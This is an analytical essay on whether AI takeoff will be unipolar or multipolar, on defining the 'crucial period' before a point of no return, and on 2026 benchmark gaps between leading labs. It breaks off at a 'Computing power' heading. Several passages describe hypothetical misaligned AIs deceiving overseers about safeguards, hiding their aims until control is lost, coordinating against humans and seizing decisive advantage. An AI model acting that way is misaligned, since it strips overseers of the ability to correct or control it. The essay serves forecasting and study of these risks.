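# Unipolar or multipolar in the crucial period of AI takeoff, and why shifts between the two matter for forecasting

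## What do takeoff, unipolar and multipolar mean?

In discussions of AI's future, a *unipolar* world is one in which a single actor has far more AI capability, or far more power derived from it, than any other. In a *multipolar* world, several actors are close enough in AI capability that none can impose its will on the rest. The terms come from international relations, where scholars count two great powers during the Cold War and one for some years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Forecasters borrowed them because the number of leading actors seems to matter a lot. If one company or government has AI far beyond everyone else's, it may be able to decide the outcome for everybody, whereas with five such actors the outcome would depend on how they bargain and quarrel with each other.

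A count of how many actors hold power must specify a time, which could be today, after AI has transformed the world, or somewhere in between. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes an in-between time called "the crucial period", which leads up to the first major potential point of no return caused by AI. A point of no return is the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Power could pass from many actors to one, or from one to many, before the crucial period ends, in which case today's count would be a poor guide.

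Writers use the terms loosely, so an example will help. In it, three projects are developing frontier AI, and nobody else is close. (A project can be a company, a state programme or a joint effort.) One of the three is six months ahead, meaning that either rival would need six months to reach the point where the leader is now.

### How fast, and how widely spread

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, which may take days or many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano preferred an economic measure, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The AI Futures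 Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses milestones, such as the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some people use the word for a single event. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as a median date for takeoff, by which he means the full automation of AI research and development. Two forecasts of "takeoff" can therefore be years apart even if the forecasters expect the same course of events.

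People usually expect a fast takeoff because they expect an *intelligence explosion*, rapid progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages are arguably visible already, since engineers now do so much of their AI work with coding agents.

The speed of AI progress is a separate question from how many projects share in it. An old debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson shows the difference. Yudkowsky expected one AI to quickly outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson disagreed. He thought machine intelligence could have the economy doubling every few months without any project getting far ahead of the others. The opposite combination, gradual growth with progress concentrated in one project,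 is also conceivable. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government joins with a leading company, requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a single human-level AI so expensive to run that the wider economy speeds up only gradually.

The speed of takeoff may still affect whether one project pulls far ahead. A six-month lead is only a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff, but a project with that lead would finish a three-month takeoff before its rivals started. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, concludes that in a slow takeoff several projects would rise together, none with a massive lead. But the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of one AI attacking another in which the length of takeoff makes no difference, since both AIs have to go through it and it cancels out. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the model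 takes as given the follower's lag and the time an attack needs, both of which faster progress might change.

Kokotajlo's own proposal blurs the distinction between takeoff speed and polarity a little. It defines a slow takeoff by how far five conditions hold, one of which is that progress is widely distributed. This is sensible because these features matter for safety, and the proposal explicitly raises the possibility that some conditions might hold without others. But if "slow" partly means multipolar, we can't ask whether a slow takeoff makes multipolarity more likely, so it is better to define the two terms separately.

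### What counts as multipolar

Writers define even "multipolar" differently, and whether the three projects qualify depends on the definition. Kokotajlo contrasts a wide distribution of progress with progress "concentrated in a few projects", so on that wording three projects would not count as multipolar even if they were exactly level. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his definition as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. The three projects meet that definition as long as none of them takes over, however far ahead the leader gets. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, and ask whether one or several will shape the future.

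The blogger Beren calls the extremes "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". One form of AI polytheism is an oligopoly, in which a small number of AIs hold each other in a more or less stable balance. If the three projects stay close, their AIs would form an oligopoly.

Policy writers often require less for AI to count as multipolar. Chatham House, the London think tank, foresees a "multipolar" AI industry, meaning one that one or two actors would struggle to dominate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes middle powers, including India, Japan and the Gulf states, as hoping for a multipolar AI world, although in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15 percent. These claims are about market share and dependence, and a country can do badly on both and still be impossible to coerce.

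The test of whether anyone can impose its will on the rest is stricter, and more relevant to forecasting catastrophe or domination. It is hard to apply when a leader is well ahead but its rivals can still resist, and the answer depends on whether one counts companies, states or the AI systems themselves. But the test does show that the example is incomplete, because "six months ahead" measures the lead in time and not what the leader could do with it.

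### The singleton

The far end of unipolarity is a *singleton*, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is much broader than the tyrant or machine running everything that most readers picture.

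A world dictatorship would be a singleton, as would a superintelligent machine that nothing could threaten or a democratic world republic whose citizens decide what it does. Bostrom also gives stranger examples. All sufficiently advanced cultures would together form a singleton if they came to hold fundamentally the same values. A moral code could become one if its followers favoured one another strongly enough that everyone else benefited from joining. A singleton doesn't have to be uniform inside. It could hold an enormous variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

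All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. A binding treaty can therefore count as a singleton too. Suppose the governments behind the three projects sign one. The treaty body is a singleton if its inspectors can find a secret training run, its enforcers can stop it, no signatory can leave, and its authority extends well beyond AI. If any signatory can leave, there are still three powers with an agreement between them. Similarly, Pimpale argues that an enforceable treaty pooling AI development in one international project would, without explicit violence, give the power to dominate to the collective leadership of the countries running it.

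A singleton differs from a unipolar world because "unipolar" describes a gap between actors and "singleton" describes how the world is governed. One actor can be far ahead without governing anyone, and three equal actors can bind themselves into a singleton without any of them having led. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies. That trend spans millennia, so it helps very little in forecasting the next ten years.

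### Leading, being able to dominate, and dominating

A lead turns into a singleton through what Bostrom's 2014 book calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. The same entry notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. A nuclear power, for example, can devastate a rival without being able to rule it.

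The leading project in the example is ahead by construction, but the example does not settle whether it could dominate, and published opinions diverge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea in Washington, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if an intelligence explosion is rapid. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the reasoning that months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Beren describes the opposite extreme, a world in which no leader can establish a decisive advantage and a project some months behind loses, at worst, some market share. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that even a power with superintelligence might not gain a large enough advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist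 James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Nobody has yet been able to test these views by observing such systems in a conflict.

A leader that could dominate might not choose to. The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States could in theory have used it to make itself a singleton. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior military men, argued for a preventive war in the early Cold War, but that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll.

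It is less clear than the story suggests whether the Americans could have done it. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier instalment of the same reading group, one commenter thought a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. The Americans certainly had a lead, but whether they could have dominated is still disputed, and they never did. Describing the episode therefore requires separate terms for having a lead, being able to dominate, and actually dominating.

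Pimpale would include willingness in the definition, because a weapon its owner would never use hardly gives a decisive advantage. That may suit someone assessing particular weapons, but Bostrom's narrower sense works better for forecasting because ability and will can change separately and for different reasons. Ability depends on technology and on what rivals have built, while will depends on which person or AI is in charge. A commenter in the reading group observed that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction, whereas an AI indifferent to risk might accept it. Humans with a decisive advantage might also have fewer scruples than Eisenhower did. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that superintelligence might allow a bloodless change of regime, in which case the objection about the death toll would no longer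 apply.

### Polarity at three different times

Suppose the three projects are multipolar today because rivals six months behind the leader can still hold out. Then AI takes over most of the research, and the leader's six-month lead becomes an enormous gap in capability. By the time the point of no return approaches, only one project matters, so the crucial period ends unipolar. Later the leader shares its technology, though it could have ruled, and the world has several powers again.

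In another equally coherent history, one project is far ahead today, but thieves copy its models, and half a dozen groups are equally advanced during the crucial period. Years later, those groups form a singleton by treaty, or one of them defeats the rest.

The literature allows for such changes but rarely discusses them at length. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* describes a multipolar scenario in which AI stagnates before anyone gains a decisive advantage, and adds that shifts in power could still produce a singleton later. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a phase in which the relative power of nations shifts dramatically cannot last long, and that it will end in a unipolar world, a multipolar world or an existential catastrophe, which may leave no powers at all. It also argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage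 at different times without using it to entrench themselves. If that is right, the history in which the leader shares its technology is the less likely of the two. But this argument depends on how holders of power behave, and the American monopoly is at least a partial counterexample.

Much apparent disagreement about polarity arises because people don't say which period they mean. Shares of computing power describe the present, while Bostrom's multipolar scenario and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's one or many superintelligences describe the outcome. Someone who points to several strong competitors today and someone who expects a singleton in the end may both be right, but neither claim covers the years in which people could still change the result.

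## Which period is the crucial one?

Kokotajlo arrived at the idea of the crucial period while arguing about whether economic growth is a good measure for AI timelines. In 2020 many forecasters used it that way. Ajeya Cotra, for example, defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. The median projection of David Roodman's model of world output reached infinity in 2047, and Kokotajlo used it to calculate a date of 2037 for transformative AI. Christiano's growth test (whether the economy completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling) had also become popular. Some people even reasoned from AI timelines to growth, telling Kokotajlo that if transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by 2032, there must be nearly an even chance that the world economy would be growing by 8 percent a year by 2025.

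*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects that economic growth is only loosely connected to the events whose timing matters to people trying to reduce AI risk.

### The point of no return

Two months earlier, in October 2020, Kokotajlo had argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to forecast is the last one on which effort still helps. The subject often came up in conversations about careers. If AI will take over in fifteen years, a career plan that produces results in twelve looks worthwhile, but it is useless if nobody can change the outcome after year ten.

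Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late while humans are still in charge. In the first, a project has built a superhuman AI but has not released it, because nobody knows how to make it safe. Other projects will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AI systems are making so much money that political opposition to slowing down has become too strong. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. Polarity matters more in the first example, where a lone project could wait, than in the third, where persuasion tools could ruin public debate whether there is one leading project or ten.

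A point of no return could come before growth speeds up. Nothing except AI seems likely to make the world economy grow much faster in the next twenty years or so. Faster growth would therefore result from new AI capabilities, after some delay. A point of no return would also result from new AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. Anyone who uses growth to date the danger has to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the delays are about the same.

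There are also reasons to expect the danger before growth picks up. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. Conquest can also be faster than growth, since factories take years to build and established firms resist newcomers, while Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. And at first, a hostile AI would only have to neutralise the people who might stop it, perhaps by helping to convince the authorities that a faulty safety scheme works. Kokotajlo does not think any of this is conclusive, and allows that the point of no return could come years after growth picks up.

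The historical analogy is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. But the Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and world growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. In the year 1000 it was unclear whether Western or Eastern powers would come to dominate the world, but by 1700, on Kokotajlo's reading, it was fairly clear that Western powers would, and non-Europeans could do little about it. Christiano had once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo replied that, if so, the equivalent of the conquests should come before growth takes off.

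This analogy is weaker than it looks, because world output is an average that includes many places where little had changed. According to estimates from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical economic data, Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, so someone watching the leading countries would have had some warning. The analogy does support the narrower claim that the world total can be a late signal. It also bears on polarity, because the European empires made their conquests while fighting each other. Kokotajlo concludes that humans cannot count on rivalry between AIs to protect them.

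### Would growth speed up first?

In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reports that it did not persuade Christiano, who still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions exist. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change position much.

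The answer depends on whether one generation of AI can spread through the economy before a much more dangerous generation arrives. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. It puts the chance of a gap under three years at 25 percent and under ten years at 50 percent. Those are one writer's guesses, but even three years would be a long time if AI were improving itself. Christiano's reply is strongest for software, which a company can sell to everyone on the day of release, and weakest for anything that needs factories or a regulator's permission.

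Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay with replies to objections, considers the objection that some extra growth should come before a catastrophe, because there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause one. Kokotajlo replies that growth speeds up only when AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent, and that by then AI may well be able to do enough to bring about at least one point of no return. The 30 percent figure is an illustration and isn't based on data.

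The order in which AI takes over jobs also matters. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own work first, when automating it last would be much better for the world. If that continues, AI research will speed up before most of the economy has changed, which would fit poorly with Christiano's prediction. But this would not show that a point of no return will follow soon after.

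Christiano's growth test has some historical support, but it has problems of its own. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still break the pattern, because it might contribute only a tiny part of the economy until near the end.

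A reply to that post works through an example in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to the level of human output. That nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest.

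The margin is thin, however. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as humans (total output then grows from 1.5 to 3 times human output). The economy has grown by only about half in the preceding four years, plus ordinary growth, so takeoff counts as fast. Whether AI output triples or quadruples each year doesn't obviously affect how many projects share in it, or whether people can still change course.

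Perhaps neither doubling will ever happen. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled one world in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them completely. Complete replacement raised annual growth by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by 2.6 at the median. If the average increase were added to growth of about 3 percent, output would double in roughly ten years. RAND assumed that advanced AI would be safe and successfully deployed, so its model does not rule out a point of no return at that pace of growth.

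### A slow takeoff without a growth test

In place of the growth test, Kokotajlo proposes five conditions for a slow takeoff:

- Warning shots: smaller failures come before any catastrophic one, and people can learn from them.
- Heterogeneity: the AIs that matter are diverse, and not all adjusted copies of the same model.
- Risk awareness: in the crucial period, many more people are much more worried about AI.
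- Multipolarity: in the crucial period, progress in AI capabilities is widespread and not concentrated in a few projects.
- Craziness: in the crucial period, many important things happen fast, and new technologies make the strategic situation different from what people expected.

The parts of the definition on multipolarity, risk awareness and craziness all mention the crucial period explicitly. The part on warning shots depends on it indirectly, because Kokotajlo equates catastrophic failures with points of no return. Most of the definition is therefore unclear if the crucial period is unclear.

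In one scenario, technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output, but a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. By the time such an AI appears, weaker but profitable systems have already alarmed everyone, there have been plenty of warning shots, and the situation is very multipolar, so takeoff is slow by the five conditions. Research then accelerates so sharply that world growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without first spending time at 30 percent, which makes takeoff fast by Christiano's growth test.

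In the contrasting scenario, a government and a leading company run a joint project. Their AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, perhaps by convincing officials that inadequate safeguards will do. The point of no return passes quickly, with a single project in the lead. But because the AI is so expensive and getting round its restrictions takes time, output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

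A forecaster who expected many projects whenever growth was gradual, and one project whenever it was explosive, would get the polarity wrong in both scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote the scenarios to make this point, but thinks growth and polarity probably are correlated to some extent. The scenarios show that growth can mislead forecasters about polarity, but not how often it would.

### Two definitions of the crucial period

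Kokotajlo's main definition ends the crucial period at the first major potential point of no return. A bracketed alternative combines the periods leading up to all such points. There can be more than one because each is only "potential", meaning that people might lose most of their influence at that point or might get through it.

How we define the crucial period can change whether it counts as unipolar or multipolar. Suppose the leader of the three projects is six months ahead. In 2028, persuasion tools come close to permanently wrecking public debate about AI, but countermeasures work and the debate recovers. AI then takes over research at the leading project, which pulls so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. In 2031, that project is about to release a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. If the crucial period ends at the first potential point of no return, it ends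 in 2028 and is multipolar. If it includes the approach to every such point, it lasts until 2031 and is multipolar at first and unipolar later. Two forecasters could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the crucial period was multipolar.

The broader definition fits this history better, because surviving 2028 does not make 2031 less dangerous. If the damage in 2028 had been permanent, there would have been little influence left to lose in 2031, and the narrower definition would have been enough. Nobody can know in advance which case applies, so the simplest fix is to name the candidate points and state the expected polarity before each one. A single figure for all of them would need weights, which Kokotajlo does not supply.

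### Finding the end of the period

People may not notice when the crucial period ends. Even with centuries of hindsight, Kokotajlo places the point of no return for European conquest only somewhere between 1000 and 1700. The point could be even harder to identify for AI. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so the period could be over while everyone still thought it was going on.

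The point of no return can be hard to date even in fiction, because it depends on which opportunities people would really have had to intervene. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes an AI called Agent-4 that comes under suspicion of misalignment. A commenter in *AI timelines and points of no return* thinks that, in one of the scenario's two endings, the point of no return comes when Agent-4's overseers declare it innocent. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the commenter would put the point earlier, at the decisions that let it become misaligned undetected, such as devoting too little computing power to checks.

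Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by choosing an event that is easier to date. For example, they could ask whether AI will be multipolar in the twelve months before it fully automates AI research. Kokotajlo's own forecasting has moved in this direction. Replying to objections in 2020, Kokotajlo conceded that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output. By 2026 Kokotajlo was forecasting the automation of AI research, using trends in company revenue and in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete alone. But a substitute like this can miss some dangers. If persuasion tools ruin public debate years before AI automates research, a forecast about those twelve months covers the wrong year.

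The loss of influence may also be gradual. Kokotajlo says so in both 2020 essays, and adds that it may have begun years ago. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity as a whole might lose influence this way, as individuals and institutions hand one decision after another to AI, often for sensible reasons, until humanity can no longer set its own goals. The crucial period would then have no definite end.

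One way to handle gradual loss of influence is to weight each year by how much influence people lose in it. Suppose they lose 10 percent of their present influence in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and the remaining 70 percent in 2029, and the world changes from multipolar to unipolar at the start of 2029. Then 30 percent of the loss happens in a multipolar world and 70 percent in a unipolar one. Nobody knows how to measure influence, so the yearly percentages would be judgements.

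People also disagree about what counts as irreversible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer restore lost human expertise and capacity. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves and how much institutions have delegated to it. But a society past that threshold might still recover by other means, such as emergency rule or a revolution.

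*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses an essay that calls it a "soft" point of no return when people could in theory turn AI off but no longer have the political will. A commenter objects that political will comes and goes, so its absence today doesn't show that it is gone for good. The essay's author answers that institutions could become so captive that no independent will to govern remains. The author also thinks it was once conceivable, but no longer is, that a single G20 country would make a ban on superintelligence its priority. The commenter still finds this easy to imagine, and suggests that China's leader could demand negotiations and threaten nuclear war.

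A more precise question removes part of this disagreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends reporting a failure to recover by some arbitrary date as its own event, rather than inferring from it that the loss is permanent. A forecaster could similarly ask whether governments, acting lawfully, could halt frontier training within two years. People can check the answer, at least roughly, but it covers only two years and one kind of remedy. No definition can remove the disagreement over whether lost political will would ever return, because that disagreement is about the future.

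Policy can also move the date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation from July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To make progress reversible, each country could put its new data centres in third countries or give its rival a switch to disable them. If the deal collapsed, both would then lose the computing power they had added since signing. The plan also lets more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The length of the crucial period and its polarity would therefore change together, so forecasters can't always estimate one while holding the other fixed.

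### When unipolarity is itself the point of no return

Forecasting polarity is most problematic when one project overtakes the rest and so deprives everyone else of influence over what happens next. The transition to a unipolar world is then the point of no return. Since the crucial period is the time before that point, it is multipolar until it ends in every case of this kind. A forecaster could correctly say that the crucial period will almost certainly be multipolar while expecting a single project to take over the world.

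Strictly speaking, the definition is not circular, because Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by lost influence, not by the number of projects. People could lose their influence while there are ten equally advanced projects, or keep it under a single dominant project that still answers to a legislature. But when the transition and the loss of influence coincide, the answer follows from the definition, regardless of the evidence about the race.

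A project may get far ahead in AI capability long before everyone else loses the ability to affect the outcome, as the American nuclear monopoly suggests, so it helps to date the two events separately. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual progress could give one project such an advantage. A project that has one might wait before using it. If there is a gap between the two events, the crucial period includes a unipolar stretch and the problem goes away.

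If the gap is only days, a forecaster can report the polarity a year before the point of no return and give a separate probability that a transition will itself end the period. Grouping that case with worlds that stay multipolar throughout would hide the event people most want to know about.

The forecaster also has to say whose influence counts. Kokotajlo's definition refers to "we AI risk reducers", but these people work at different projects. When one project pulls ahead, safety researchers at its rivals may lose nearly all their influence, while those inside the leading project may have more than ever, provided that its managers, or its AI, still act on their advice. In that case, the crucial period would continue for them into the unipolar world.

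## Who counts as a pole, and how close are the leaders in 2026?

A pole is an actor that counts as a separate power. Suppose two of the three projects discussed earlier are American companies and the third is a Chinese company. One rival has licensed the leader's model and the other has stolen it, so all three run copies of the same AI. The world is then multipolar if we count the three companies, bipolar if we count the two states, and unipolar if we count the one AI.

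The Council on Foreign Relations counts states as poles and calls today's AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. But the Council also describes the leading companies as geopolitical actors, and the dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon supports that. In late 2025 and early 2026 they clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even though American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. A company that can refuse its own government is a separate actor, at least for now. If the government requisitioned every AI company's data centres, several poles would become one without any change in the technology.

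How to count poles depends on the danger. If executives or officials might use AI to seize power, the poles are the groups of people who can give an AI orders. If AIs might pursue aims of their own, the poles are the AIs, or the groups of AIs that would act together. In the example, three groups of people give orders as long as the AI obeys, but there may be only one actor left if it stops obeying.

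### Are many copies one actor?

In an online forum argument about how to count such copies, one participant put the chance of a unipolar takeoff between 50 and 90 percent. The estimate covered cases where one AI or "copy-clan" (a group of copies of the same AI) was far enough ahead during the relevant period, and cases where the AIs that mattered had such similar values and worldviews that they would not seriously fail to cooperate. The participant was more confident of a weaker claim, that AIs would cooperate too well for humans to keep control by playing them off against each other.

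The other participant wondered whether humans could ban AIs from coordinating, since people who plot a coup risk betrayal by informers. That probably wouldn't work for long, because dictatorships tend to have coups eventually. This participant also defined "multipolar" differently, as a world containing agents with appreciably different values. Small differences in training data or randomness in training might produce such agents, since humans disagree about a great deal despite being almost clones of one another and learning in much the same way.

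The first participant replied that people care about polarity because they worry about conflict, so the definition should depend on whether conflict is a significant possibility. The first participant agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not by the other definition. Someone could therefore give better than even odds to either answer, depending on the definition, without changing their expectations.

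They also discussed AIs with somewhat different values under a common system of governance. People usually treat the United States as one actor, although it has 330 million people, and even a single brain contains conflicting emotions and intuitions. The second participant concluded that we tend to see many entities when conflict between them is a real possibility, which returns to the first participant's definition.

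That definition makes polarity depend on a prediction about behaviour, so two equally strong powers that would never fight count as one pole. It may be better to ask whether any member could leave the group and act against it. The same test distinguishes a treaty that creates a singleton from one that doesn't. A copy-clan counts as one actor if its members could not defect or would not want to. The forum estimate also combines a claim about capability with a claim about values, and the available figures for 2026 are relevant only to the claim about capability.

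### Homogeneous and heterogeneous takeoff

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls a takeoff homogeneous if it involves only one AI or many copies of the same AI, and heterogeneous if it involves many AIs from very different training regimes. The most important similarity is in alignment, or how well an AI's aims match what people want from it. The AIs in a homogeneous takeoff are all about equally aligned or misaligned, while in a heterogeneous takeoff some may be aligned and others not.

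Homogeneity makes the alignment of the first advanced AI critical, because later AIs will probably resemble it. A sudden takeoff would also make it critical, but homogeneity does so even if progress is gradual. One critic replied that homogeneity doesn't make sudden change more likely, since the usual arguments against sudden jumps apply to a population of AIs as well as to a single one. Another reader asked why nobody could make an aligned system misaligned by training it further. A third expected rival projects to use the same learning algorithms but produce different trained models. One tentative argument is that models behave more alike as they get larger.

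A takeoff's homogeneity doesn't determine its polarity. Three rival companies that use nearly the same methods could produce a homogeneous takeoff in a multipolar world, and one company could train several quite different AIs. Similar AIs also won't necessarily cooperate. Some people expect misaligned AIs to be misaligned for the same reason, but two AIs that each want control of the same data centres have a reason to fight over them. A copy-clan can act as one only if its members want the same outcome, rather than each wanting control for itself.

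### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The best public evidence of how close the leading companies are comes from organisations that run the same tests on every major model. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general ability. The table shows each company's best score on this version.

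| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Google took first place in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model then open only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). On 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI had passed Gemini 4 Carbon's score within 20 days of Google taking the lead. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third. First place had changed hands twice in about three weeks, and the three companies were within four points of each other.

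Four points is a small gap on this index. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. On a separate coding index, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a score of 59 for Google's model and 58 for Anthropic's two best.

A company that has fallen behind can also catch up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google's new model scored 53 on the version of the index then in use, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before that, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model outside its smaller Flash class. The last such model had scored 30, though one of the Flash models had reached 41.

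Who leads depends on the tests. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Google led the LiveBench 2.0 benchmark in November with 87.4 percent, while Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 84.9. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, no model led on all nine of its tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best result on one of the coding tests.

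### Open-weight and Chinese models

Moonshot later published Kimi's weights, the model's trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Publishing weights spreads AI capability directly, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

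Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on its capability index from January to May 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. So a rival could be close in general ability but well behind in a skill that matters in a conflict.

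Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of tasks they can complete. Its figures can also be used to convert that lead in time into a lead in capability. If the task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. With faster doubling, the same 4.4 months would mean a larger lead in capability.

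A gap given as a percentage is harder to interpret. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But in the same month Kimi scored 46 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 21 percent below the leader's 58. We can't tell from either percentage how long China would need to catch up, or what the leader could do in the meantime.

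### Computing power

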